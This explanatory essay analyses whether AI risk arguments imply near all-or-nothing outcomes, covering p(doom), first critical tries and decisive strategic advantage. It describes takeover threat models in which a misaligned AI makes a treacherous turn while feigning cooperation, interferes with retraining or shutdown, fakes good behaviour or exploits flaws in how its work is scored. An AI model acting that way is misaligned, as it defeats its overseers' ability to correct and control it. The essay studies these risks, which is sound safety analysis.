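# Premises in AI Risk Arguments That Make Catastrophe Nearly All-or-Nothing

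## What it means for AI outcomes to be nearly all-or-nothing

Some arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) imply that the future will be either extremely bad or extremely good, with little chance of anything in between. They usually start from misalignment, meaning that an AI system has aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Suppose a company builds a misaligned system far more capable than any human. People cannot stop it from pursuing its aims, and everyone dies. If researchers have instead learned beforehand how to align such a system, the same capability goes into curing diseases and ending poverty, and the result is close to an ideal world.

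*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* summarizes the all-or-nothing view and rejects it. The essay presents its summary as a deliberate simplification of what people believe on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, and does not attribute the view to any particular thinker. On this view, the probability distribution over how good the future will be has two tall peaks, one near 0% of the possible value and one near 100%, with almost nothing between them.

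Prominent people do talk this way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. This leaves no probability for anything in between. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) quoted an earlier remark by Amodei that if AI did not destroy humanity, things would go "not just fine" but "really, really great". He made these remarks to journalists, and may well have left out middling outcomes that he would have included in a longer answer.

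### Two peaks or one long tail

Most familiar dangers, by contrast, cause harm of every size. Small earthquakes are common, large ones are rare, and very large ones are rarer still. Roughly the same is true of wars and epidemics. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme sizes falls off slowly, so that an enormous event remains possible even though most events are small. Harm from AI could follow this pattern, with many frauds and outages, some accidents that kill hundreds, a few disasters that kill millions, and a small chance of something that kills everyone.

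Someone who expects a heavy tail can still be pessimistic. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that small changes in the thickness of such a tail can massively change the chance of extreme outliers. Such a person disagrees with the simple story about what else could happen. If the tail is heavy, the world will probably see harms of many sizes before the largest one, if it ever comes.

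Outcomes are near-binary, or nearly all-or-nothing, when there is substantial probability at both ends of the scale and little in between. This is a stronger condition than being bimodal, which only requires the probability density to have two separate peaks. A bimodal distribution could peak at 30% and 70% of the scale and still have plenty of probability between them. The middle share, defined as the probability that the outcome falls between 10% and 90% of the chosen scale, is a rough measure of how much probability lies between the ends. The cut-offs are a convention. The middle share would be 80% if every point on the scale were equally likely, and it is zero in Amodei's forecast, read literally.

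AI outcomes can be ranked by harm or by value, and the two scales can rank the same future very differently. The harm scale runs from no harm to total loss, and its most obvious unit is the number of deaths. The value scale runs from a worthless future to the best achievable one, so it leaves out futures with so much suffering that they are worse than nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people conserve giant pandas. That outcome might be mild when measured in deaths, but it is close to the worst on the value scale.

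Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes the opposite case. It distinguishes existential risks from global dangers that humanity could endure, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years. Either would be horrific and would kill enormous numbers of people, yet a recovery could leave most of the long-term future intact. The usual definition of an existential catastrophe therefore depends more on how much value is lost than on how many people die, and it covers both human extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

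### How the scale changes the shape

Even when outcomes are measured in deaths, the shape of a forecast depends on the scale of the axis. An imaginary forecast might assign a 10% chance to between 1 and 10 deaths from AI, a 10% chance to between 10 and 100, and so on up to a 10% chance to between 1 billion and 10 billion. The upper limit is somewhat above the present world population.

This forecast is flat on a logarithmic axis, where each power of ten takes up the same width. The middle 80% of that axis runs from 10 deaths to 1 billion, so the middle share is 80%. On a linear axis, where each death takes up the same width, the middle 80% runs from 1 billion deaths to 9 billion. That range covers most of the last power of ten and none of the others, so the middle share of the same forecast drops to about 9.5% (the base-10 logarithm of 9, divided by 10).

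A forecast can leave the middle of the linear axis almost empty without being all-or-nothing. This distribution has a single peak, at the low end, and only about 0.5% of the probability lies above 9 billion deaths. If the tail falls faster, with each power of ten half as likely as the one below it, the middle of the linear axis holds under 0.1% of the probability, and near-total loss is less likely still. The table compares these cases with an invented forecast that is near-binary.

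| Forecast and axis | Lowest tenth of the axis | Middle share | Highest tenth of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each power of ten equally likely, logarithmic | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Each power of ten equally likely, linear | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Each power of ten half as likely as the last, linear | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| A near-binary forecast, linear | 70% | 5% | 25% |

A near-binary forecast assigns non-negligible probability to both extremes and almost none to outcomes in between. Ruling out intermediate outcomes is not enough to support such a forecast, because nearly all the probability could still be at one extreme.

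The linear axis is the natural choice for comparing policies, because it counts every life the same. But it can badly mislead when the question is whether the world would get some warning before the worst happened. A disaster that killed 10 million people would be far deadlier than any industrial accident on record, and governments would presumably react to it, but it sits at 0.1% of the linear axis, almost indistinguishable from no harm. In the forecast where each power of ten is equally likely, the chance of between a thousand and a billion deaths is 60%, and that whole range lies in the lowest tenth of the linear axis.

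### Speed, wording and opinion

Discussions of AI risk often confuse whether outcomes are nearly all-or-nothing with other questions, such as how quickly harm arrives. A sudden catastrophe can be partial, as when a power grid fails within seconds and engineers restore it the next day, and total loss can happen slowly. Speed can still affect the total amount of harm by leaving people no time to respond.

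Wording can also make outcomes seem all-or-nothing. The question "Will there be an existential catastrophe?" has two possible answers, however probability is spread across outcomes. People in the field call their probability of "yes" their p(doom), but you can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% what the other 90% looks like, or how bad the 10% would be. For example, the forecast that spreads probability equally across powers of ten in the death toll is far from binary, even though it gives a 10% chance that AI kills at least a billion people.

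One way to tell whether a forecast is nearly all-or-nothing is to change the number of deaths that counts as doom and see how much the probability of doom changes. In the forecast that gives each power of ten in deaths the same probability, the chance of doom is 20% if doom means at least 100 million deaths, 10% if it means a billion, and about 0.5% if it means 9 billion. In the near-binary forecast from the table, the chance stays between 25% and 30% for any threshold between 1 billion and 9 billion deaths, because little probability falls in that range.

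Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar list that includes permanent disempowerment. A takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against humanity's will, is hard to classify because it may leave people alive. In *quick polls on agi doom*, an informal online poll, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but it shows that two people with the same p(doom) may be forecasting different events.

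The third source of confusion is disagreement among forecasters. Published estimates of p(doom) cover almost the whole range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at nearly 100%. How much forecasters disagree doesn't show whether the outcomes themselves are nearly all-or-nothing. A hundred forecasters could agree on 20% and all expect the outcome to be close to one extreme or the other. If half of them were instead sure of disaster and half sure of success, each forecast would have a single peak, and two peaks would appear only when somebody averaged the forecasts.

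It is unclear whether AI experts divide into two camps over catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of those invited, and concluded that they cluster into two viewpoints, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Its evidence is that people who think catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own and that humans can always switch them off. But these answers would also go together if experts were spread evenly along one line from relaxed to alarmed. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the average answer was 3.13 on a five-point scale. The standard deviation was 1.19, well below the 2 that an even split between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" would have given.

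A dispute over an online poll about extinction from AI concerned the same problem. The answers had clustered in the lowest and highest of four ranges. A writer discussing the poll argued that small disagreements would have produced a bell curve, so people must be using fundamentally different methods to reach their estimates. A commenter replied that the ranges had created the split. The commenter preferred to measure probability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which turns 50% into 0, 1% into about −4.6 and 99% into about +4.6. On this scale, certainty either way is infinitely far out, so the poll's two outer ranges have no end, while the inner two are short. Widely scattered answers will therefore mostly land in the outer ranges.

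The commenter judged the results consistent with a single bell curve in log-odds, centred at −2.5 (a probability of about 8%) with a standard deviation of 5. Converted to ordinary probabilities, this curve puts about 52% of people below a p(doom) of 10%, 17% above 90%, and only 30% in between, so a single peak in log-odds appears as two clusters. The reply can explain the results without two separate camps, but it still implies wide disagreement, since the range within one standard deviation of the centre runs from 0.06% to 92%.

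The same conversion to log-odds could in principle make near-binary outcomes disappear, but there is less reason to use it here. Log-odds suit beliefs because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. That reason doesn't apply to the value of the future. A future with half the achievable value is worth half as much, whatever scale we plot it on.

### Why the shape matters for decisions

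In a 2013 email printed beneath Nick Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply the likely futures divide into a very good group and a very bad one. If many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are, the concept helps less, and deciding what to do takes a more complicated calculation. Bostrom leaned towards the two-group view but allowed that some factors, such as global values and coordination, might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

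Bostrom had earlier proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: when acting for the general good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, whose authors reject both Maxipok and the thesis of a two-peaked future that would support it (they call it Dichotomy), has a formula that shows what the rule leaves out. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if the world does avoid it. An action changes these to P′ and K′. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the action changes expected value by

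(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving world better. Only the first term matters under Maxipok. The paper's test case is a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. The first term is +0.01K and the second is −0.05K. The world government is the right choice under Maxipok, even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04K.

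If the future were all-or-nothing, the second term would be close to zero and p(doom) would be the only number anyone needed. The example also shows that this condition is strict. A future that has lost 5% of its value may still be in the top tenth of the value scale, so an empty middle is not enough. The upper peak must also be narrow compared with the achievable changes in probability.

Whether outcomes are nearly all-or-nothing also affects more ordinary planning. If harms come in every size, people can learn about large accidents from small ones, and measures that only limit the damage are worthwhile. When outcomes are nearly binary, a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, and there is little partial damage to limit.

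*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* assigns considerable probability to intermediate outcomes and expects the future to remain a compromise among many parties, as the present is. It gives four reasons. First, AI will improve gradually, and weaker systems will have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could overpower humanity. Second, abilities will be uneven, so a superhuman mathematician need not be superhuman at anything else. Third, people will be able to trade with AIs. Fourth, alignment may prove fairly easy, but humanity may still not pursue the most ambitious moral goals. Each reason contradicts one of the many assumptions in the simple all-or-nothing story. Most of that story's premises explain why control of the future would go entirely one way, and the last two concern what that control is worth.

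- Alignment involves a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.
- One side can gain what Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage: enough superiority in technology and other means to achieve complete world domination.
- A misaligned AI will make a treacherous turn, behaving cooperatively while weak and turning on its developers once it is strong enough to win, so that there is no warning shot, no visible and survivable failure that reveals the danger before it becomes unrecoverable.
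- Where there are many AI systems, they will suffer a correlated failure, going wrong together because they share a cause or influence one another.
- Competition in AI is a winner-take-all process, in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, until one party holds almost everything.
- If humanity loses control to AI, it loses nearly everything of value.
- If humanity keeps control, the future will come close to the best achievable one.

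## Alignment failures that cannot be retried

All-or-nothing arguments about AI risk usually begin with the premise that alignment has to work on the first critical try. The best-known statement of this premise is in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that developers have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, meaning a level at which a misaligned system would kill everyone on Earth. Such a system might be able to design molecular machines and pay someone online to mix the ingredients, or to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

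Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems before that point. After it, a sufficiently bad mistake would kill them, so they could not learn from it. Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from being unable to retry. He wrote that if people could jump back four years each time an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this passage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) and builds on it as the standard version of the idea.

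### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky (2026) defends the premise in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with three historical cases in which serious people prepared carefully and failed anyway. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.)

A remote repair channel can only fix faults that leave the channel working. The designers of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander expected to need remote repairs, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. After six years on Mars, its battery began to degrade, and on 11 November 1982 NASA sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging too far. The new code overwrote the code that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and engineers never regained contact. For AI, the equivalent of the repair channel is people's ability to retrain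 a system or switch it off, and one commenter on the essay noted that an AI could interfere with those mechanisms.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months in zero gravity. They also had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics essentially perfectly. Yudkowsky grants that these advantages helped, since the mission would otherwise have failed much sooner. They still did not prevent the failure, and AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

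The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929, would have served the country well in the First World War. It had gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days to cross the forest, and more probably a week, which would give French troops time to get there. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly, with enough air cover to keep French bombers away, and France fell. The French had applied the lessons of the previous war and learned those of the new one too late to avoid defeat.

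Yudkowsky also uses this case against people who take comfort in gradual progress. The German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France could not watch the first battalion, rebuild the Maginot Line and be ready for the next. The example shows only that a gradual process can be too fast. Whether an AI crisis would be too fast depends on how quickly it develops compared with how quickly people can respond. One reader of the essay asked whether such a crisis might unfold slowly enough for a worldwide ban on training new models to work partway through.

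Some commenters disputed the history, saying that the French had built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where the main French army could meet it, and that the Line largely succeeded in this. Yudkowsky replied that war games had revealed the danger in the Ardennes and that the high command had disregarded it. A more serious objection was that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked. In a war, each side only has to make fewer mistakes than the other. A single attempt doesn't make failure likely unless the task is also hard or the real thing differs a lot from the rehearsals.

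### What cannot be undone and what cannot be learned

The premise combines the weak claim that people cannot undo a successful takeover with the strong claim that developers will not learn enough from experience with weaker systems to prevent one.

Carlsmith points out that every existential risk has the weak property by definition, since nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Many harmless actions have it too. If someone sips from a bottle of water that turns out to contain a deadly poison, they will die and can't learn from the mistake. The sip is a critical try in that sense, but it doesn't worry anyone, because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith's other example is a small experiment near a supervolcano. If it somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could try again, but that is no reason to cancel the experiment if all the evidence suggests that it is safe.

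A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay pressed the same point, asking whether there was any extinction problem that people would *not* call one-shot. If the term only means that extinction is irreversible, it adds nothing. Another commenter replied with a narrower definition, under which a problem is one-shot only if the attempt itself rules out another. An approaching asteroid mostly sets a deadline, and there may be time for a second deflection mission if the first fails. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence also fits the narrower definition if the system could stop people from launching another.

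Understood this way, the weak claim is very hard to dispute, because a system able to take control of the world could presumably also stop people from taking it back. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, although he rejects many of Yudkowsky's other views. Carlsmith accepts it only if some AI, or some group of AIs, does become able to take over. He doesn't think it obvious that any single system will gain that ability, and he wants people to work to prevent it.

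The strong claim is far more contentious. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where less is at stake, in conditions close enough to the real ones. The core worry about AI is that such practice won't work, and Carlsmith stresses that this is a separate claim from the impossibility of a retry. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) later called the fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

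Yudkowsky's case for the strong claim starts from the fact that developers can only learn from experiments that don't kill everyone. The systems in those experiments are therefore too weak to win, and they can work this out if they reason correctly. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because the same person can work out which sum is worth stealing. A commenter who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism compared this to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, doesn't help unless there is some reason the results would apply to the full-yield bomb.

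Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot before the critical try. They can already study small-scale models of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding the insides of AI systems that they can't yet meet. Developers can also keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so alignment doesn't have to hold across a single enormous jump. He also expects AIs to be able to speed up alignment research before any AI is catastrophically dangerous.

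The bomb comparison is a fair challenge to the argument from continuous training. Each step in capability may be small, but one of them could still give a system the ability to take over. Continuous training helps only if the system's aims survive that step. But as Carlsmith notes in a footnote, the ability to take over comes in degrees. Successive systems may have rising odds of success instead of crossing one clear threshold, in which case some early attempts could fail and people could learn from them.

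Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In most fields, a wrong theory eventually produces something that doesn't work, and people notice. Here, a company could keep selling systems that work well but have never faced a situation where an alignment failure would be irreversible. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

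Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that talk of a first critical try played down the importance of trial and error on noncritical tries. Marks expanded on this view in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, arguing that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which depends heavily on what people have done with the weaker systems before it. People can use those systems to do alignment research, test safeguards and make the world harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how long the weaker systems are around, how well people use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

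Recent experience partly supports this picture. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* observes that AI has progressed more incrementally than some people feared, through many successive versions, which has let researchers iterate. It quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." But all this experience comes from systems that could not have taken over. It shows that there have been many non-critical tries, which Yudkowsky does not deny.

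A faster takeoff would leave less time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported, secondhand, that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

### Learning something and learning enough

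Yudkowsky replies that he never said people would learn nothing. He accepts that NASA learned from earlier probes and that France learned from the First World War, but asks whether they learned enough. One of his defenders imagined a painter, Alice, who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent. Telling her that she is neglecting how selling paintings helps to pay the rent doesn't answer her question.

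This clears up a common misreading. As several commenters replied, it also turns the argument into a dispute about how much will carry over from weaker AIs to one that could take over, and analogies can't settle that. Marks agreed with the commenters and wrote that the essay had not changed his mind on that point.

Yudkowsky argues that the jump from harmless AIs to a superintelligence will change conditions far more than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space did for Mars Observer, and he considers the opposite view too foolish to defend. He is probably right about the size of the change, since nobody has a theory of AI that compares with physics. But the size of the change doesn't establish how likely alignment is to fail, and neither does the success of the moon landing.

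Space missions are hard to use for estimating the chance that AI alignment fails, because the answer depends on which project we think alignment resembles. A former aerospace engineer wrote in the comments that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites that university teams often build from standard parts, never made contact or went silent within days. The same commenter estimated that a talented but naive team would have about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on the Moon or Mars at the first attempt, which is a failure rate of about 99.7%.

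People who accept that there will be a critical try disagree almost as widely about the risk from AI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in the same discussion that if the first critical try were the only problem, he would expect about a two-thirds chance of success. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% under the companies' current plans, but only after adding further tries, competitive pressure, secrecy, and poor understanding of how AI works. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds an AI takeover plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's arguments do not justify a probability above 98%.

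The strong claim is therefore much less secure than the weak one. Nobody has measured how well alignment transfers to a system that could take over, and measuring it directly would require making the critical try. Researchers can collect indirect evidence by checking whether methods that work on one generation of AI keep working on the next. Frequent failures would support Yudkowsky's view, while repeated success would be weaker evidence against it, because the step to a system that could take over might still be different.

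### How critical tries shape a distribution

Irreversibility puts some probability on permanent total loss, but it does not determine how much or what happens if a try succeeds. Suppose developers face three independent tries, each with a 20% chance of failure. If every failure is fatal, humanity survives all three with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. The remaining 48.8% is the probability of total loss, with none left for outcomes in between.

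Now suppose that half of all failures are survivable, causing losses somewhere in the middle of the scale, and that developers carry on afterwards. The chance of a fatal failure is then 10% at each try, so the probability of total loss over three tries is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The chance that nothing fails is still 51.2%, and the remaining 21.7% is the chance of an outcome in the middle.

The table adds two cases. In one, developers learn so much from a survivable failure that they never fail again. In the other, they learn enough beforehand to cut the chance of failure to 5% per try.

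| Three independent tries | Total loss | Middle | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% failure per try, all fatal | 48.8% | 0% | 51.2% |
| 20% failure per try, half fatal | 27.1% | 21.7% | 51.2% |
| The same, but no failures after a survivable one | 24.4% | 24.4% | 51.2% |
| 5% failure per try, all fatal | 14.3% | 0% | 85.7% |

Perfect learning from a survivable failure makes little difference here, because the first failure is as likely to be fatal as survivable, and half the time there is no chance to learn from it. Learning before any failure greatly reduces the probability of total loss but still leaves almost no probability on intermediate outcomes. The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano is therefore mostly about how likely total loss is. If preparation cut the risk to 1% per try, the probability of total loss would be only 3%. The forecast would then be barely near-binary, because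 nearly all of the probability would be on good outcomes.

Survivable failures fill the middle of the distribution of outcomes. Yudkowsky agrees that people can imagine mistakes with a superintelligence that would not wipe out humanity, but he says this doesn't change his core idea. That is reasonable if the idea is that a sufficiently severe mistake would be final. But the shape of the distribution depends heavily on what fraction of mistakes are that severe.

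One commenter on the essay suggested that the fraction might depend on how the AI is misaligned. An AI that is secretly waiting to seize power gives people one chance, while one that has learned to exploit flaws in how people score its work, or that behaves erratically in new situations, may do survivable damage. Kokotajlo hoped that developers could make more failures survivable by adding layers of monitoring and backup, and by offering AIs some payment for cooperating. He also wanted realistic rehearsals, in which the AI cannot tell that it is being tested, so that developers would have some relevant experience before the critical try.

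Failures at full scale are not always total. Nielsen (2026) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 in *Which Future?*. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Nobody could undo the explosion, but the world and the weapons programme survived it. Viking 1 is a milder example, since NASA permanently lost the lander only after six years of use.

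However, a survivable disaster counts towards the middle share only if it is large enough. On a linear scale of deaths, Castle Bravo is indistinguishable from zero. The 21.7% in the example requires enormous failures that are still not final, such as the death of a billion people or more. If most survivable failures are smaller than that, they reduce the chance of total loss without adding much to the middle share.

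The number of critical tries also matters. Ten tries with a 5% chance of failure each give about a 40% chance of total loss. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any generation could turn out misaligned. He and Marks think the series will end once AIs are capable and trustworthy enough to handle what follows. If it never ended, the risk per try would have to fall quickly for there to be any chance of avoiding disaster forever. Disaster would eventually be certain if the risks were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of having avoided disaster would never fall below 50%.

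These calculations all treat the tries as independent, which may well be wrong. Carlsmith notes that our uncertainty may concern a fact that developers' skill doesn't affect, such as whether ordinary training produces AIs that fake good behaviour. If one such fact decided all three tries in the example, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of total loss would be 20% instead of 48.8%. Partial losses would be no more likely, since the first failure would still be fatal.

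The 51.2% chance that nothing fails covers only this one kind of disaster. An AI that reliably does what its developers want could still serve a dictator, or help people build a comfortable world that falls far short of the best one. Getting through every critical try may be enough to reach the good end of the harm scale, but the outcome could still be almost anywhere on the value scale.

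## Enough power to decide everything

An attempt to align an AI is critical only if failure would leave the AI able to take over. Such an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats having this advantage and using it as separate questions, according to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A holder that used it could set up a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major coordination problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

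In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith defines a unilateral form, in which one AI agent could take over without help from any other AI. Copies of a system count as one agent if they are working towards the same outcome in the world, and so do successors trained to have the same goals. Systems from different companies that merely happen to want similar things do not. This matters because, as Grace notes, AIs could together be far more capable than humanity without any of them having a decisive advantage, if different people controlled them. (Groups of AIs that could win together are a separate premise.)

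The term describes a state of affairs, which an AI might reach through a sudden jump in ability or through decades of slow growth, and might then hold for years without acting. Once it has the advantage, the outcome depends on its choices rather than its abilities. It no longer has to bargain with people or hide from them, as an AI just short of this point still does, so a small difference in power can separate total control from none.

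### From more power to total control

Economists who study conflict have a simple formula for how power turns into results. If A and B are the power of the two sides, A's share of control is

Aᵏ / (Aᵏ + Bᵏ).

The exponent k measures how decisive an advantage in power is. When k is 1, control is proportional to power, so a side with twice its rival's power gets two thirds of the control. When k is 10, the same side gets 99.9%. As k grows without limit, the stronger side's share approaches 100%, however narrow its lead.

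A forecast also needs an assumption about how unequal the sides will be. Suppose the natural logarithm of A/B follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Neither side has an edge on average, and about two-thirds of the time the stronger side has less than 2.7 times the power of the weaker one. The middle share is the probability that neither side gets more than 90% of the control.

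| k | Share of control with twice the rival's power | Lead needed for a 90% share | Middle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 9 times the rival's power | 97% |
| 3 | 89% | 2.1 times | 54% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.25 times | 17% |
| 35 | almost 100% | 1.06 times | 5% |

The rows differ only in how power converts to control. In all of them, the forecast of power has a single peak at equality. When k is 10, both sides keep a real share of control only if their levels of power are within 25% of each other, which is uncommon.

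Two peaks appear once k exceeds about 1.41 (k² > 2). That is a low threshold, and passing it doesn't make the outcome nearly all-or-nothing. When k is 1.5, the peaks lie at about 22% and 78% of control, and the middle share is still 86%. The middle share doesn't fall to 5% until k is about 35, when a lead of 6% settles everything, and few real conflicts are that sensitive.

But k doesn't have to do all the work. The middle share depends only on k multiplied by the standard deviation, so huge gaps in power have the same effect as a very decisive contest. With k at 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the middle share is again 17%. One standard deviation would then be a 22,000-fold gap, which is absurd for two countries today but perhaps not for a superintelligence and everyone else. Most people who expect a decisive advantage are expecting a gap of this kind. (Christiano, in a guest note to Grace's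 summary, thought a 10,000-fold jump in one team's productivity conceivable but unlikely.)

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows who will be ahead. If A has 2.7 times B's power at the median and k is 10, A has a 78% chance of getting more than 90% of control, B has an 11% chance of doing so, and the remaining 11% covers the outcomes in between. A bigger expected lead moves nearly all the probability to A's end. A decisive contest produces extreme results, but both extremes have substantial probability only when the winner is truly uncertain.

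Economists also read the formula as A's chance of winning outright. On that reading, one side takes everything even when k is 1, and the middle share is always zero. The numbers in the table therefore apply only where the two sides can divide control, as states do today.

### What makes superiority decisive

Superiority is decisive when the stronger side can win before the weaker side can hurt it. Commenters on Grace's summary debated the sixteenth-century Spanish conquests, in which Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Some objected that disease had killed many of the defenders and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

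Superiority is much less decisive when the weaker side can keep hurting the stronger one. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because they let a state that is losing on every other measure destroy its enemy's cities. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can't make its government do things it is determined to refuse. If North Korea keeps even a tenth of the control over such matters, and we measure power by the size of the economy, k in that contest is at most about 0.3.

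So k can vary, and between nuclear states it may change abruptly. It stays low while the weaker side can retaliate, and it could become very high if the stronger side found a way to prevent retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) lists the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence among the conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

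### Finding every weapon at once

Luisa Rodriguez put this claim to two specialists in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a podcast interview for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani was a technology official at the White House. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive.

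Deterrence depends on a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force, known as a second strike. Lalwani named three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy every enemy weapon before launch, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks leaders use to detect an attack and order a response. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the enemy launches.

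Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers mostly have to listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. AI could help searchers by combining faint signals from sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

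Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is good at problems like searching satellite images for trucks, and Winter-Levy accepts that it could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But even a defender whose AI is worse than the attacker's can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster.

The attacker has to destroy all of these weapons at nearly the same moment. If there are 100 and it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it needs about a 99.9% chance against each. Independence is a simplification, since one breakthrough in sensing might expose all the submarines together and one good decoy might hide many of them.

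Missile defence has similar problems. Interceptors must hit warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, within about half an hour of launch, while cheap decoys fly alongside. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other forms of nuclear attack, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

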